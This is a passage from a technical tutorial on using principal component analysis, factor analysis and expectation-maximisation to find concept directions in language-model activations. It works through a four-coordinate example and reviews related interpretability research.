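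The components are wrong here because PCA requires them to be perpendicular, and the model's directions a and b are not. If a and b were perpendicular, the two variances would be equal, and PCA could return any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane. PCA recovers size and colour separately only if their directions are perpendicular and their variances differ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting language models, considers the perpendicularity requirement a poor fit for neural networks, whose features often correlate or partly overlap.

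PCA also cannot give every feature its own component if a model represents more features than it has coordinates, because PCA's components are perpendicular and a space with d coordinates has room for only d perpendicular directions. Cunningham and colleagues start from the hypothesis of *superposition*, which holds that models do represent more features than they have coordinates, by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. This can work if only a few features are active at a time.

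Components from real models do look mixed. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) applies PCA to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. It examines the top ten components in three models with the *logit lens*, which multiplies a direction by the model's output matrix to show which tokens the direction would make more likely. The components favoured words such as *reasoning*, *rationale* and *fact* at one end, and words of agreement such as *indeed* and *correct* at the other, along with rare programming terms such as *MockMvc* that have no obvious connection with sycophancy. Some of this apparent mixing may come from the logit lens, which skips all the layers between the direction and the output.

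### Principal components and sparse autoencoder features

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues made one of the first systematic comparisons of how interpretable the directions found by different methods are. GPT-4 read passages in which a direction was strongly active and described what they had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the direction would be on other passages, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity was the direction's interpretability score. The researchers scored 150 directions from each method. Sparse autoencoder features scored far higher than principal components in the early layers of Pythia-70M, but the advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared in the final layer.

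They also looked for properties that made a feature interpretable. Among the autoencoder features, the variance of a feature's activity was almost uncorrelated with its interpretability score (0.02). Skew, which is high when a feature is usually quiet and occasionally very active, had a correlation of 0.20 with the score.

In a separate test, they replaced parts of Pythia-410M's activations on sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to" with those from a sentence with a different name. They needed to replace fewer autoencoder features than principal components to get the same change in the model's output. However, *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for separating related facts such as a city's country and its language, grouped autoencoders with PCA as unsupervised methods whose features have no obvious meanings.

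More recent work uses *sparse probing*, one of the tests in the standard benchmark *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). For a given concept, the test selects the few features whose average activity differs most between examples with and without the concept, and trains a classifier on those features alone. High accuracy means that a few features hold much of the information about the concept. Karvonen and colleagues found that all their autoencoders clearly beat raw coordinates on this test, but that different types of autoencoder scored similarly.

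Liu and Han used the same test to compare PCA with *independent component analysis* (ICA). Like PCA, ICA first centres the data and removes correlations, but it then rescales every direction to the same variance. Variance can no longer rank the directions, so ICA looks for those along which the data are least Gaussian. If a direction represents something specific, such as finance, most tokens should have values near zero along it and a few should have values far from zero, which makes the distribution heavy-tailed rather than Gaussian. In GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, averaged over eight datasets, ICA consistently beat PCA and was competitive with publicly available sparse autoencoders. Liu and Han conclude that non-Gaussianity is a better signal than variance for finding useful features.

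Liu and Han made the comparison reasonably fair to PCA by splitting each principal component into a positive and a negative feature, so the classifier could use either end. The two ends of a component may represent different things, whereas an autoencoder feature has only one end because its activation cannot be negative.

Autoencoders can also reconstruct activations more accurately than PCA. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders, with 64 active features per activation, captured more of the variance outside the first component than PCA did with 64 components. This is possible because the proof that PCA is optimal applies to a single subspace for all activations, while an autoencoder can choose a different 64 features for each activation.

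PCA is much more reproducible than autoencoders, however. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, varying only the random starting values, and ranked the features by how much worse the model's predictions got when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run. The first principal component caused this, because each autoencoder represented it with a different set of features. When Delisle and Tan removed that component before training and added it back to the output, the share of top-50 features with a match rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

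## What factor analysis assumes about factors and noise

In the four-coordinate example, PCA kept the coordinate with the largest variance and lost the pattern that the other three share. Factor analysis (FA) separates shared variation from variation specific to one coordinate. It models activations as the result of a few hidden variables that move many coordinates together, plus some separate variation in each coordinate.

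### The model

The model is

x = mu + Lz + e

Here z contains the k latent factors. The loading matrix L has d rows and k columns, and each entry is how much one coordinate changes when one factor increases by 1. The last term, e, is noise. Both z and e are Gaussian with mean zero and independent of each other. The factors are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the covariance of z is the identity matrix I. The covariance of e is the diagonal matrix Psi, which gives each coordinate i its own noise variance, psi_i.

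To find the covariance of x, multiply its deviation from the mean by its own transpose and take the average, written E:

E[(Lz + e)(Lz + e)^T] = L E[zz^T] L^T + L E[ze^T] + E[ez^T] L^T + E[ee^T] = LL^T + Psi

The two middle terms are zero because the factors and the noise are independent. For two different coordinates i and j, the result is

cov(x_i, x_j) = L_i1 L_j1 + … + L_ik L_jk

and for a single coordinate it is

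var(x_i) = L_i1² + … + L_ik² + psi_i

The noise contributes only to the variances, so the factors must account for every covariance, and Psi accounts for the remaining variance in each coordinate. Tipping and Bishop, in *Probabilistic principal component analysis* (1999), regard this as the fundamental difference from PCA, which "effectively treats covariance and variance identically".

The model also has far fewer parameters than the full covariance matrix. With d = 4,096 and k = 10, L and the diagonal of Psi together have about 45,000 entries, while S has 8.4 million distinct entries.

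### The assumptions one by one

*Linearity* means that raising a factor by 1 always adds the same vector to the activation. Varying one factor therefore moves the activation along a straight line, so a circle, such as the one that activations for the days of the week tend to form, needs at least two factors.

*Gaussian factors* can take any value, and values near zero are the most likely. For ANIMALS, this would mean a continuum of animals, most of them close to the average, whereas real sentences are about specific animals, such as a lion or a frog.

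Assuming that the factors are independent does not restrict the subspace. If the factors were correlated, with covariance matrix Phi, the covariance of x would be L Phi L^T + Psi. A model with uncorrelated factors and loading matrix L Phi^(1/2) gives exactly the same covariance, and the columns of L Phi^(1/2) span the same subspace as those of L.

*Separate noise* is a more demanding assumption. Given the factors, the noise in each coordinate must be independent of the noise in every other coordinate. If anything outside the k factors makes two coordinates vary together, the model is wrong.

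The assumption that *noise is independent of the factors* requires the activations to scatter equally widely at every value of z. This fails if activations vary more across sentences about lions than across sentences about frogs. The formula LL^T + Psi still holds if the noise and the factors are uncorrelated, but the model's estimate of how precisely an activation determines its factors will be wrong.

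### Solving the four-coordinate example

In the example, the first three coordinates have variance 1.5 and every pair of them has covariance 1. The fourth has variance 5 and no covariance with the rest. With one factor, L is a single column (l_1, l_2, l_3, l_4), and the covariances give these equations:

l_1 l_2 = l_1 l_3 = l_2 l_3 = 1

l_1 l_4 = l_2 l_4 = l_3 l_4 = 0

Multiplying l_1 l_2 by l_1 l_3 and dividing by l_2 l_3 gives l_1² = 1. The first three loadings are therefore all 1 (or all −1, which is the same factor with its sign reversed), and l_4 is 0. Subtracting the squared loadings from the variances leaves the noise:

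L = (1, 1, 1, 0)^T

Psi = diag(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 5)

LL^T + Psi equals S exactly. With one dimension, FA finds the shared direction that PCA missed and assigns all the variance of the fourth coordinate to noise. Real samples never match exactly, so software searches for the L and Psi that make the data most probable, usually by expectation-maximisation.

Whether this is the better answer depends on what the coordinates represent. If the first three tracked sentence length and the fourth tracked how dangerous the animal is, FA would discard the fourth coordinate, the useful one, and PCA would keep it. FA cannot distinguish a factor that moves only one coordinate from noise in that coordinate, because neither produces covariance between coordinates. A factor that shares no coordinates with other factors must move at least three for FA to identify it, because with two, the single equation l_1 l_2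 = 1 has infinitely many solutions.

If we ask for too many factors, different subspaces can fit S equally well. With k = 2, we could add a second column (0, 0, 0, a) and reduce psi_4 to 5 − a², or add (a, 0, 0, 0) and reduce psi_1 to 0.5 − a². Both fit S perfectly. Tipping and Bishop point out that the factors of a two-factor model need not include the factor of the one-factor model. In PCA, the existing components stay the same as k increases.

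### Estimating the factors from an activation

Once L and Psi are known, an activation x gives a probability distribution for z, the *posterior*. By Bayes' rule, its logarithm is, apart from a constant,

−½ z^T z − ½ (x − mu − Lz)^T Psi^(−1) (x − mu − Lz)

The first term favours small factors, and the second favours factors that explain x well. The expression is quadratic in z, so the posterior is Gaussian. Setting its derivative to zero gives the mean:

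(I + L^T Psi^(−1) L)^(−1) L^T Psi^(−1) (x − mu)

The covariance is (I + L^T Psi^(−1) L)^(−1), which is the same for every activation. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to infer factors from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, as part of a model that combines many factor analysers.

In the example, Psi^(−1) is diag(2, 2, 2, 0.2), so L^T Psi^(−1) L = 6. For a centred activation, the posterior mean is

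(2/7)(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)

and the variance is 1/7, which is a standard deviation of 0.38. The fourth coordinate has no effect. The activation that deviates from the mean by (2, 2, 2, 1), which PCA reduced to (0, 0, 0, 1), has a factor of 12/7, or 1.71. Multiplying by L gives (1.71, 1.71, 1.71, 0).

The estimated factor value is 1.71 rather than 2 because noise may have raised all three coordinates. Factor analysis would also give a noisier coordinate less weight, since each coordinate's weight is proportional to its loading divided by its noise variance. PCA makes neither adjustment when computing scores.

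### Probabilistic PCA

Tipping and Bishop asked what happens if the noise has the same variance in every coordinate, so that Psi = sigma² I. They called the result *probabilistic PCA*. Unlike general factor analysis, it has a closed-form solution:

sigma² = (λ_(k+1) + … + λ_d) / (d − k)

L = U_k (Λ_k − sigma² I)^(1/2) R

Λ_k is the diagonal matrix of the k largest eigenvalues, R is any k by k rotation, and the noise variance is the average of the eigenvalues that PCA would discard. For any R, the columns of L span the same subspace as the columns of U_k, so PCA is the form of factor analysis that assumes equal noise in all coordinates.

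In the example, the eigenvalues are 5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5. With k = 1,

sigma² = (3.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 1.5

and L is (0, 0, 0, 1.87), which points along the fourth coordinate, just as in PCA. The covariance that this solution implies is diag(1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 5). It has all four variances right but misses the covariances among the first three coordinates altogether. One-factor FA matches both, and the density it gives a typical activation is nearly twice as high. With k = 2, probabilistic PCA also reproduces S exactly, with sigma² = 0.5, but it spends one of its two dimensions on the fourth coordinate.

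As sigma² approaches zero, the posterior mean approaches an ordinary projection onto the subspace. For any positive sigma², the posterior mean shrinks towards zero, as in FA.

A probability model also lets us check how well a fit predicts new data. Tipping and Bishop used 38 examples from a group of plant viruses, each with 18 measurements, and estimated the average negative log-probability of unseen examples. It was 14.8 for probabilistic PCA with two factors and 19.6 for a Gaussian with no covariances. A Gaussian with an unrestricted covariance matrix scored 3,193.5 because it had far too many parameters for 38 examples. Concept datasets often have even fewer examples relative to their number of dimensions.

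### Rotating the factors

Let Q be any k by k rotation matrix. Replacing L with LQ leaves the covariance unchanged:

(LQ)(LQ)^T = LQQ^T L^T = LL^T

We cannot determine which of the two loading matrices is right, however much data we have. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the span of the loadings as meaningful, rather than any single column.

In the earlier example, a model represents an animal's size and colour along two directions, a and b, that are not perpendicular. Unlike PCA, FA can have a and b as the columns of its solution. But the columns (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 fit equally well, and they mix size and colour as PCA's components do.

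*Varimax*, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser proposed in 1958, is a rule for choosing among the rotations. It takes the variance of the squared loadings in each column, adds these up, and selects the rotation with the largest total. This favours factors that have large loadings on a few coordinates and almost none on the others. Suppose one factor moves coordinates 1 to 3 and another moves coordinates 4 to 6:

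| Loadings | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Varimax total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) | 0.5 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 × (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.71 × (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) | 0 |

Varimax picks the original loadings. It doesn't change the subspace, and the factors remain uncorrelated. (Other methods, called oblique rotations, let the factors correlate.)

Varimax rotates factors so that each loads heavily on only a few coordinates. This helps in psychology because the coordinates are named variables, such as school subjects. A factor that loads on classics, French and English, but not on mathematics, looks like verbal ability. The coordinates of a residual stream have no names, so varimax is useful there only if the language model tends to concentrate features in a few coordinates.

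### Rescaling and rotating the coordinates

Rotating the factors leaves the activations alone. We can also transform the activations themselves, and here PCA and FA behave in opposite ways.

If we multiply each coordinate by its own constant, with D as the diagonal matrix of constants, the covariance becomes

D(LL^T + Psi)D = (DL)(DL)^T + D Psi D

The noise covariance D Psi D is still diagonal, so the new solution is the old one in different units. Halving the fourth coordinate in the example changed the direction PCA found, but FA would keep L = (1, 1, 1, 0) and reduce psi_4 from 5 to 1.25. Probabilistic PCA lacks this property because its rescaled noise covariance, D sigma² I D, no longer has equal entries on its diagonal.

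If we rotate the activations with a matrix R, the noise covariance becomes R Psi R^T. This is generally not diagonal unless all the noise variances are equal, so probabilistic PCA can follow the rotation and FA cannot. One rotation that turns the fourth axis into (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 gives this covariance matrix:

```
       1.875  1.375  1.375  0.375
S' =   1.375  1.875  1.375  0.375
       1.375  1.375  1.875  0.375
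       0.375  0.375  0.375  3.875
```

PCA's first component is now (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, which is its old first component rotated. One factor can still reproduce S' exactly, but its loadings are now (1.17, 1.17, 1.17, 0.32). This direction is 21 degrees from PCA's component and 69 degrees from the rotated version of FA's earlier direction. The variance of the old fourth coordinate is no longer private to a single coordinate, so the factor must account for most of it.

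FA therefore depends on the coordinates used to record the data. If those coordinates are arbitrary, the distinction between factors and noise is also arbitrary.

### What the noise could be in a transformer

Neuroscientists apply factor analysis to recordings from many neurons. A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and private noise represents the part of this variability that the neuron does not share with the others.

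A transformer's forward pass, the computation that turns a text into activations, gives the same activations every time for the same text and weights, apart from tiny rounding differences. The noise term e therefore has to represent whatever the k factors leave out about the text, such as its topic, length or grammar.

That information may well affect several coordinates at once. Suppose sentence length moves m coordinates by equal amounts. It then adds a block of m² equal entries to the covariance matrix, with m of them on the diagonal. Psi can absorb only the diagonal entries, which make up the whole block when m is 1 but only one entry in 4,096 when m is 4,096. In the second case, FA has to treat sentence length as a factor, just as it would treat the animal.

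We can state the requirement more precisely with the between-class and within-class covariances, S_B and S_W. Suppose the factors determine the animal and nothing else. Then Lz is the difference between an animal's mean and the overall mean, e is the difference between one sentence and its animal's mean, and the two covariance matrices are

S_B = LL^T

S_W = Psi

FA isolates the concept under these conditions only if S_W is diagonal. Anyone with labelled sentences can check this by computing S_W and looking at its off-diagonal entries. I expect many to be large, because two sentences about lions can differ in topic and grammar, and a model probably represents each of these across many coordinates.

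FA's noise assumption makes little difference when a very large number of small, unrelated features point in random directions. Their combined covariance is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so FA would find nearly equal noise in every coordinate, and its subspace would be close to PCA's. FA can improve on PCA only where noise differs between coordinates, which requires at least some coordinates to be special.

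### Whether residual-stream coordinates are special

A model has a *privileged basis* when something about it makes its coordinate axes different from other directions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains why we wouldn't expect the residual stream to have one. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through learned weight matrices, so if we rotated the stream and adjusted all those matrices to match, the model would compute the same function in different coordinates. We would therefore expect a large feature to contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each of the stream's d coordinates.

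In a model with 200 million parameters, they found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes had values above 6 or below −6, their threshold for an outlier. They also measured the *kurtosis* of the values within each activation, which is 3 for a Gaussian and higher when a few values are much larger than the rest. The kurtosis was far above 3, but after a random rotation of the activations it was almost exactly 3.

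To find the cause of the heavy tails, Elhage and colleagues replaced the model's normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike, but the heavy tails remained. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, and it performed as well as before. The kurtosis of the stream was 3, and the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates that the layers compute in. This left the training algorithm, Adam, as the main suspected cause because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately, though they did not consider this proven.

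Later work supports the suspicion. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a model with 12 million parameters had no privileged basis when trained with simple stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) predicts that, for coordinates inside attention heads, Adam, RMSProp and Lion depend on the choice of axes, while gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo do not. If the same is true of the residual stream, the usefulness of FA may depend on the optimizer used to train the model.

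These studies concern whether the coordinates are unusual, but unusual coordinates are not necessarily meaningful. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coordinates are meaningful in 12 models from six families. They matched each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another and measured the correlation on new sentences. They then repeated the test after randomly rotating the first model's activations. If the coordinates were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference.

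The average correlation fell from 0.27 before rotation to 0.25 after it, a small drop that occurred in all 12 pairs. De Varda and colleagues found similar drops when they matched coordinates with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and with linguistic features such as correct grammar or the pleasantness of a word. But the best rotation they could find always matched better than the original coordinates, and much better when the comparison was with other models or linguistic features. They call the coordinates "partially canonical".

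They left out the first token, whose enormous activations had inflated the results, so those activations do not explain the effect. They also found that the weights for predicting a linguistic feature were concentrated in fewer coordinates than after any random rotation. This gives some justification for varimax, but it supports the noise assumption less, because a feature that occupies five coordinates still makes those five correlate.

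Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found little sign of preferred directions in 12-layer models the size of GPT-2. After he aligned two models by the directions they use for output words, their directions for concepts were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions. He also inserted fixed random rotations in the middle of the network before training, and the choice of rotation made no difference to the quality of the models that trained successfully. This evidence is compatible with the small effect in the 12 models, because two models can arrange their concepts differently while each concentrates some features in a few of its own coordinates.

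The clearest candidates for private variation are outlier coordinates. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studies last-layer coordinates that have extreme values for most inputs, and attributes them to the model's tendency to predict common words. As with massive activations, FA can treat such a coordinate as noise only if it varies independently of the others.

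I think this evidence supports using FA to guard against a few outlier coordinates. It doesn't support the idea that Psi separates a concept from everything else in the text, since most of what a model represents appears to be spread over many coordinates.

### Gaussian factors and discrete concepts

The Gaussian assumption matters less for finding the subspace than for interpreting the factors. FA's likelihood depends on the data only through their mean and covariance, so any distribution of z with the same covariance gives the same L and Psi.

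Suppose the factor in the example is a yes-or-no property, with z equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. It has mean 0 and variance 1, so S is unchanged and FA still finds the direction (1, 1, 1, 0). But its estimates of z are now poor. With Gaussian noise, the correct posterior mean is

tanh(2(x_1 + x_2 + x_3))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. If the three coordinates add up to 0.5, this gives 0.76, fairly strong evidence for z = 1, whereas FA gives 0.14. If they add up to 6, the correct value is practically 1 and FA gives 1.71, which is impossible for this property. FA also considers z = 0 the most likely value, although it never occurs.

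The Gaussian assumption also leaves the factors free to rotate, because uncorrelated Gaussian variables with equal variances have the same joint distribution after any rotation. If the true factors are independent and non-Gaussian, usually only one set of directions makes them independent, and independent component analysis can find it. FA fits a Gaussian, so it doesn't use the information that could have separated size from colour.

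Real activations seem to be far from Gaussian. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) attributes this, on theoretical grounds, to the residual stream, which carries earlier non-Gaussian values forward unmixed. A layer that thoroughly mixes its coordinates would bring their distribution closer to a Gaussian.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from discrete concepts instead. In their model, each concept is a variable with a finite number of values, and concepts may depend on one another in any way. They prove that a language model's final representation f(x) of a text x is then approximately

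f(x) ≈ A [log p(z_1 | x); …; log p(z_l | x)] + b

where A is a matrix, b is a fixed vector, and the brackets stack the log-probabilities of every value of every concept, given the text. The proof needs three conditions. The model's output vectors for different words must be varied enough, the text must almost completely determine the concepts, and changing the next word must have little effect on the probabilities of the concepts.

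This model is linear, like FA, but its hidden variables are neither Gaussian nor independent. The log-probability that the animal in a text is a lion is −0.01 when the text makes the probability 99%, and −4.6 when it makes it 1%. Over many sentences, the values for *lion* would form one clump near zero and another far below it. The values for different animals also depend on each other because their probabilities add up to 1.

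Under this account, FA is still largely useful to a researcher who only wants the subspace. If only one concept varies in the data, the activations vary only within the span of that concept's columns in A, and both PCA and FA can recover the directions of this variation. However, the theorem strictly applies only to the final representation, and researchers often look for concepts in the middle layers.

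Liu and colleagues also built a method to recover the log-probabilities themselves. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it encourages the probabilities, rather than their logarithms, to be sparse, because a log-probability of zero means the value is certain. They trained it on 200 million tokens and compared its features with separate estimates of the log-probabilities from pairs of texts that differ in one concept. The best version had an average correlation of about 0.70 to 0.80 with these estimates, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, it often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant.

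The correlation test somewhat favours their method because it measures the quantity the method tries to recover. They did not compare it with FA or PCA. They also replaced the exponential function with similar functions that behave better numerically, so the sparsity they impose only approximates the kind the theory requires.

### A Gaussian over probe vectors

Gaussian Concept Subspace fits a Gaussian to the weight vectors of linear probes rather than to activations, so it is not a form of factor analysis, as its name might suggest. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Beyond Single Concept Vector* to find a more stable direction for a concept such as *bird* than a single probe provides. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 texts that match the concept and 5,000 that do not. They drew 1,000 of each kind at random, trained a probe on the language model's activations, and repeated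 this 1,000 times. They then fitted the Gaussian to the 1,000 weight vectors.

The spread of Zhao and colleagues' Gaussian shows how much the probe changes from one random selection of texts to the next, whereas factor analysis on activations describes how birds differ. If they had used many more texts for every probe, the Gaussian would have shrunk towards a single vector, even though the birds would have differed as much as before.

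They also assumed that the coordinates of the weight vectors are independent, so their covariance matrix is diagonal. In factor analysis notation, this is the model mu + e, with no loading matrix. The weight vectors then form a cloud around one direction that extends into all d dimensions, with no k-dimensional subspace in which to look for kinds of birds.

Zhao and colleagues used the method to make Llama-2-7B write joyful film reviews when the prompt asked for angry ones. They steered with the average of vectors drawn from within one standard deviation of the mean, which should be close to the average probe. GPT-4o's joyfulness ratings peaked at 2.98 for this vector, 3.02 for a single probe trained on all the texts and 1.80 for the difference in means. At those peaks, GPT-4o rated the text from the averaged vector as less repetitive and chaotic than that from the single probe (4.9 versus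 5.9, where lower is better).

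## Fitting factor analysis by expectation-maximisation

Software fits factor analysis to real activations by searching for the L and Psi with the highest likelihood.

### The likelihood

Let M = LL^T + Psi be the covariance that the model implies. For n activations, the logarithm of their joint probability density, or *log-likelihood*, is

−(n/2) [d log 2π + log det M + tr(M^(−1) S)]

The determinant, det M, measures how widely the model spreads its probability, so the second term penalises a distribution that is too broad. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The last term penalises a distribution that is too narrow in directions where the data vary. The best mu is the sample mean for any L and Psi, so we compute it only once.

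If we knew Psi, we could divide each coordinate by the standard deviation of its noise. All the noise variances would then be 1, and the solution for probabilistic PCA would give

L = Psi^(1/2) U_k (Λ_k − I)^(1/2)

where U_k and Λ_k contain the leading eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the rescaled covariance, Psi^(−1/2) S Psi^(−1/2). If we knew the best L, we could get the noise from Psi = diag(S − LL^T). But each formula needs the answer to the other, and no general formula solves both at once. Probabilistic PCA avoids the problem because equal noise rescales every coordinate by the same amount, which leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

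D. N. Lawley proposed a simple iterative solution in 1940. According to *ML estimation for factor analysis*, it usually converged, but nobody could guarantee that it would, and it sometimes produced imaginary numbers. Because of these problems, Rubin and Thayer used expectation-maximisation (EM) instead in *EM algorithms for ML factor analysis* (1982).

### The two steps

If we knew the factors z for every activation, we could fit the model by ordinary regression. Regressing each coordinate on the factors would give L, and the variance of the residuals would give Psi. EM replaces the unknown factors with their posterior distribution under the current L and Psi, updates L and Psi by the same regression, and repeats. *Factor Analysis in Detail* (Gundersen, 2018) explains the model and its fitting at length. Zoubin Ghahramani and Geoffrey Hinton (1996) wrote the steps in the following form.

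The *E-step* computes

B = L^T (LL^T + Psi)^(−1)

E[z] = B(x − mu)

A = I − BL + BSB^T

Here E[z] is the posterior mean for one activation, and A is the average of E[zz^T] over all activations. The *M-step* then updates the parameters:

L_new = S B^T A^(−1)

Psi_new = diag(S − L_new B S)

In A, the term BSB^T is the covariance of the estimated factors, and I − BL is the remaining uncertainty about them. Leaving out the uncertainty would treat the estimates as the true factors. De Leeuw (2009), in *Maximum Likelihood in Generalized Fixed Score Factor Analysis*, explains that when the factor values are themselves parameters to fit, the likelihood can grow without limit, because one factor can match a coordinate exactly and let that coordinate's noise variance shrink to zero. Lawley encountered this problem in 1942, and it can happen with any number of activations.

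### Why the likelihood never falls

For any distribution q over the factors,

log p(x) = F(q) + KL(q, p(z|x))

where F(q) is the average of log p(x, z) − log q(z) under q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. F is therefore never greater than log p(x).

The E-step sets q to the current posterior, so the divergence is zero and F equals the log-likelihood. The M-step keeps q fixed and chooses the L and Psi that maximise F. An iteration therefore cannot lower the log-likelihood, because the new log-likelihood is at least as large as the new F, which is at least as large as the old F, which was equal to the old log-likelihood. *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (Dempster, Laird and Rubin, 1977) established this for a wide class of models and gave factor analysis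 as an example.

### Two iterations by hand

In the four-coordinate example, the three shared coordinates each have variance 1.5 and pairwise covariance 1, and the unrelated fourth has variance 5. We start from L = (1, 1, 1, 1) and Psi = I, so all four coordinates have the same initial loading and noise variance.

The first E-step gives B = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and A = 0.2 + 0.62 = 0.82. Dividing SB^T = (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 1) by A gives loadings of 0.854 for the shared coordinates and 1.220 for the fourth. The new noise variances are 1.5 − 0.854 × 0.7 = 0.902 and 5 − 1.220 × 1 = 3.780.

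The fourth coordinate's loading has gone up, because a coordinate with a large variance has a large influence on the estimated factor, but its noise variance has gone up much more. Each coordinate's weight in B is proportional to its loading divided by its noise variance. This ratio is now 0.946 for a shared coordinate and 0.323 for the fourth, so the second E-step gives B = (0.248, 0.248, 0.248, 0.085), with A = 0.943.

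The lower weight reduces the fourth loading directly. This coordinate has no covariance with the others, so its covariance with the estimated factor is just its variance times its own weight, 5 × 0.085 = 0.423, down from 1. For each shared coordinate, the covariance with the estimated factor also includes contributions from the other two, and it rises from 0.7 to 0.868. Dividing by A gives new loadings of 0.920 for the shared coordinates and 0.448 for the fourth. In the next iteration, the fourth coordinate has a smaller loading and more noise, so its weight falls again.

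| Iteration | Shared loading | Fourth loading | Shared noise | Fourth noise | Log-likelihood per activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −7.68 |
| 1 | 0.854 | 1.220 | 0.902 | 3.780 | −6.71 |
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.448 | 0.702 | 4.811 | −6.48 |
| 3 | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.575 | 4.990 | −6.43 |
| 4 | 0.953 | 0.016 | 0.528 | 5.000 | −6.42 |
| Exact solution | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | −6.41 |

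### Avoiding the large inverse

The formula for B contains the inverse of a d by d matrix. For d = 4,096, computing it takes tens of billions of multiplications per iteration. But M is a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of rank k, so we can use the *matrix inversion lemma*:

(LL^T + Psi)^(−1) = Psi^(−1) − Psi^(−1) L (I + L^T Psi^(−1) L)^(−1) L^T Psi^(−1)

Inverting Psi only means taking the reciprocal of each noise variance, and the other inverse on the right is of a k by k matrix. At the start of the example, that matrix is the single number 1 + 4 = 5, so the inverse of M is the identity matrix minus a matrix in which every entry is 1/5. The determinant simplifies in the same way:

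det M = det(Psi) × det(I + L^T Psi^(−1) L)

Of the remaining steps, multiplying S by B^T takes the most computation, about d²k multiplications, or 168 million for k = 10. With few activations, we can reduce this number by never computing S. If the rows of X are the centred activations, then SB^T = (1/n) X^T (XB^T), which takes about 2ndk multiplications. For 200 activations this is 16 million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

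### Starting values and local maxima

Some starting values of L cannot work. If L starts at zero, B is zero and L stays at zero. If two columns of L start equal, they stay equal, and the model has one fewer factor than intended. Small random loadings avoid both problems.

Even with a sensible start, EM can end at a *local maximum*, where every small change lowers the likelihood although a better solution exists elsewhere. Rubin and Thayer reported that their example had several maxima that were not rotations of each other. Peter Bentler and Jeffrey Tanaka disputed this in 1983, and Rubin and Thayer replied the same year in *More on EM for ML factor analysis*. The four-coordinate example has local maxima, so they can occur in factor analysis regardless of who was right about Rubin and Thayer's dataset.

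Suppose we start EM from the probabilistic PCA solution, which has a loading of 1.87 on the fourth coordinate, and add a tiny loading on each of the other three. Each iteration multiplies these tiny loadings by 0.7, so they shrink towards zero, when they would have to grow for the factor to describe the shared pattern. The same happens from any start of this kind where the fourth loading is above 1.69 and the fourth coordinate's noise variance is 5 minus the square of that loading. EM then stops at a log-likelihood of −7.09 per activation, although −6.41 is possible.

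Starting from PCA on the raw activations is therefore risky, because the fit can keep a factor for a coordinate that should be treated as noise. It is safer to start each noise variance at the coordinate's variance and take the loadings from PCA on standardised data, or to try several random starts and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

Another traditional choice is to start each noise variance at the part of its coordinate's variance that the other coordinates cannot predict. This fails when there are fewer activations than coordinates, because the other coordinates can then usually predict each one perfectly, so all the starting values are zero.

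### Slow convergence and when to stop

In the example, the fourth loading shrinks quickly, eventually by a factor of seven per iteration. The shared loadings converge more slowly. Their distance from 1 falls by only about a quarter per iteration, and they take about 18 iterations to come within 0.001. However, the direction of L is within one degree of its final direction after four iterations, so someone who only wants the subspace can stop earlier than someone who wants the noise variances.

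We can see where the slowness comes from by rewriting the update for L as

L_new = L + Psi G A^(−1)

where G is the gradient of the average log-likelihood with respect to L. EM is therefore a form of gradient ascent that chooses its own step sizes, and the step for each coordinate is proportional to its noise variance. Nobody has to tune the steps, but they become tiny for coordinates with little noise.

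Most software stops when the likelihood barely improves, but a small improvement can mean that EM is slow and still far from the maximum. If each iteration reduces the error in the parameters by 1%, the remaining improvement in likelihood is about 49 times the latest one. A better check is to run a few hundred more iterations and measure how far the subspace turns.

*ML estimation for factor analysis* proposes a faster alternative, conditional maximisation, which maximises the likelihood over some parameters while holding the others fixed.

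### Noise variances that go to zero

Suppose three coordinates each have variance 1. The first has covariance 0.8 with each of the others, and those two have covariance 0.5 with each other. Solving for one factor as before gives

l_1² = 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.28

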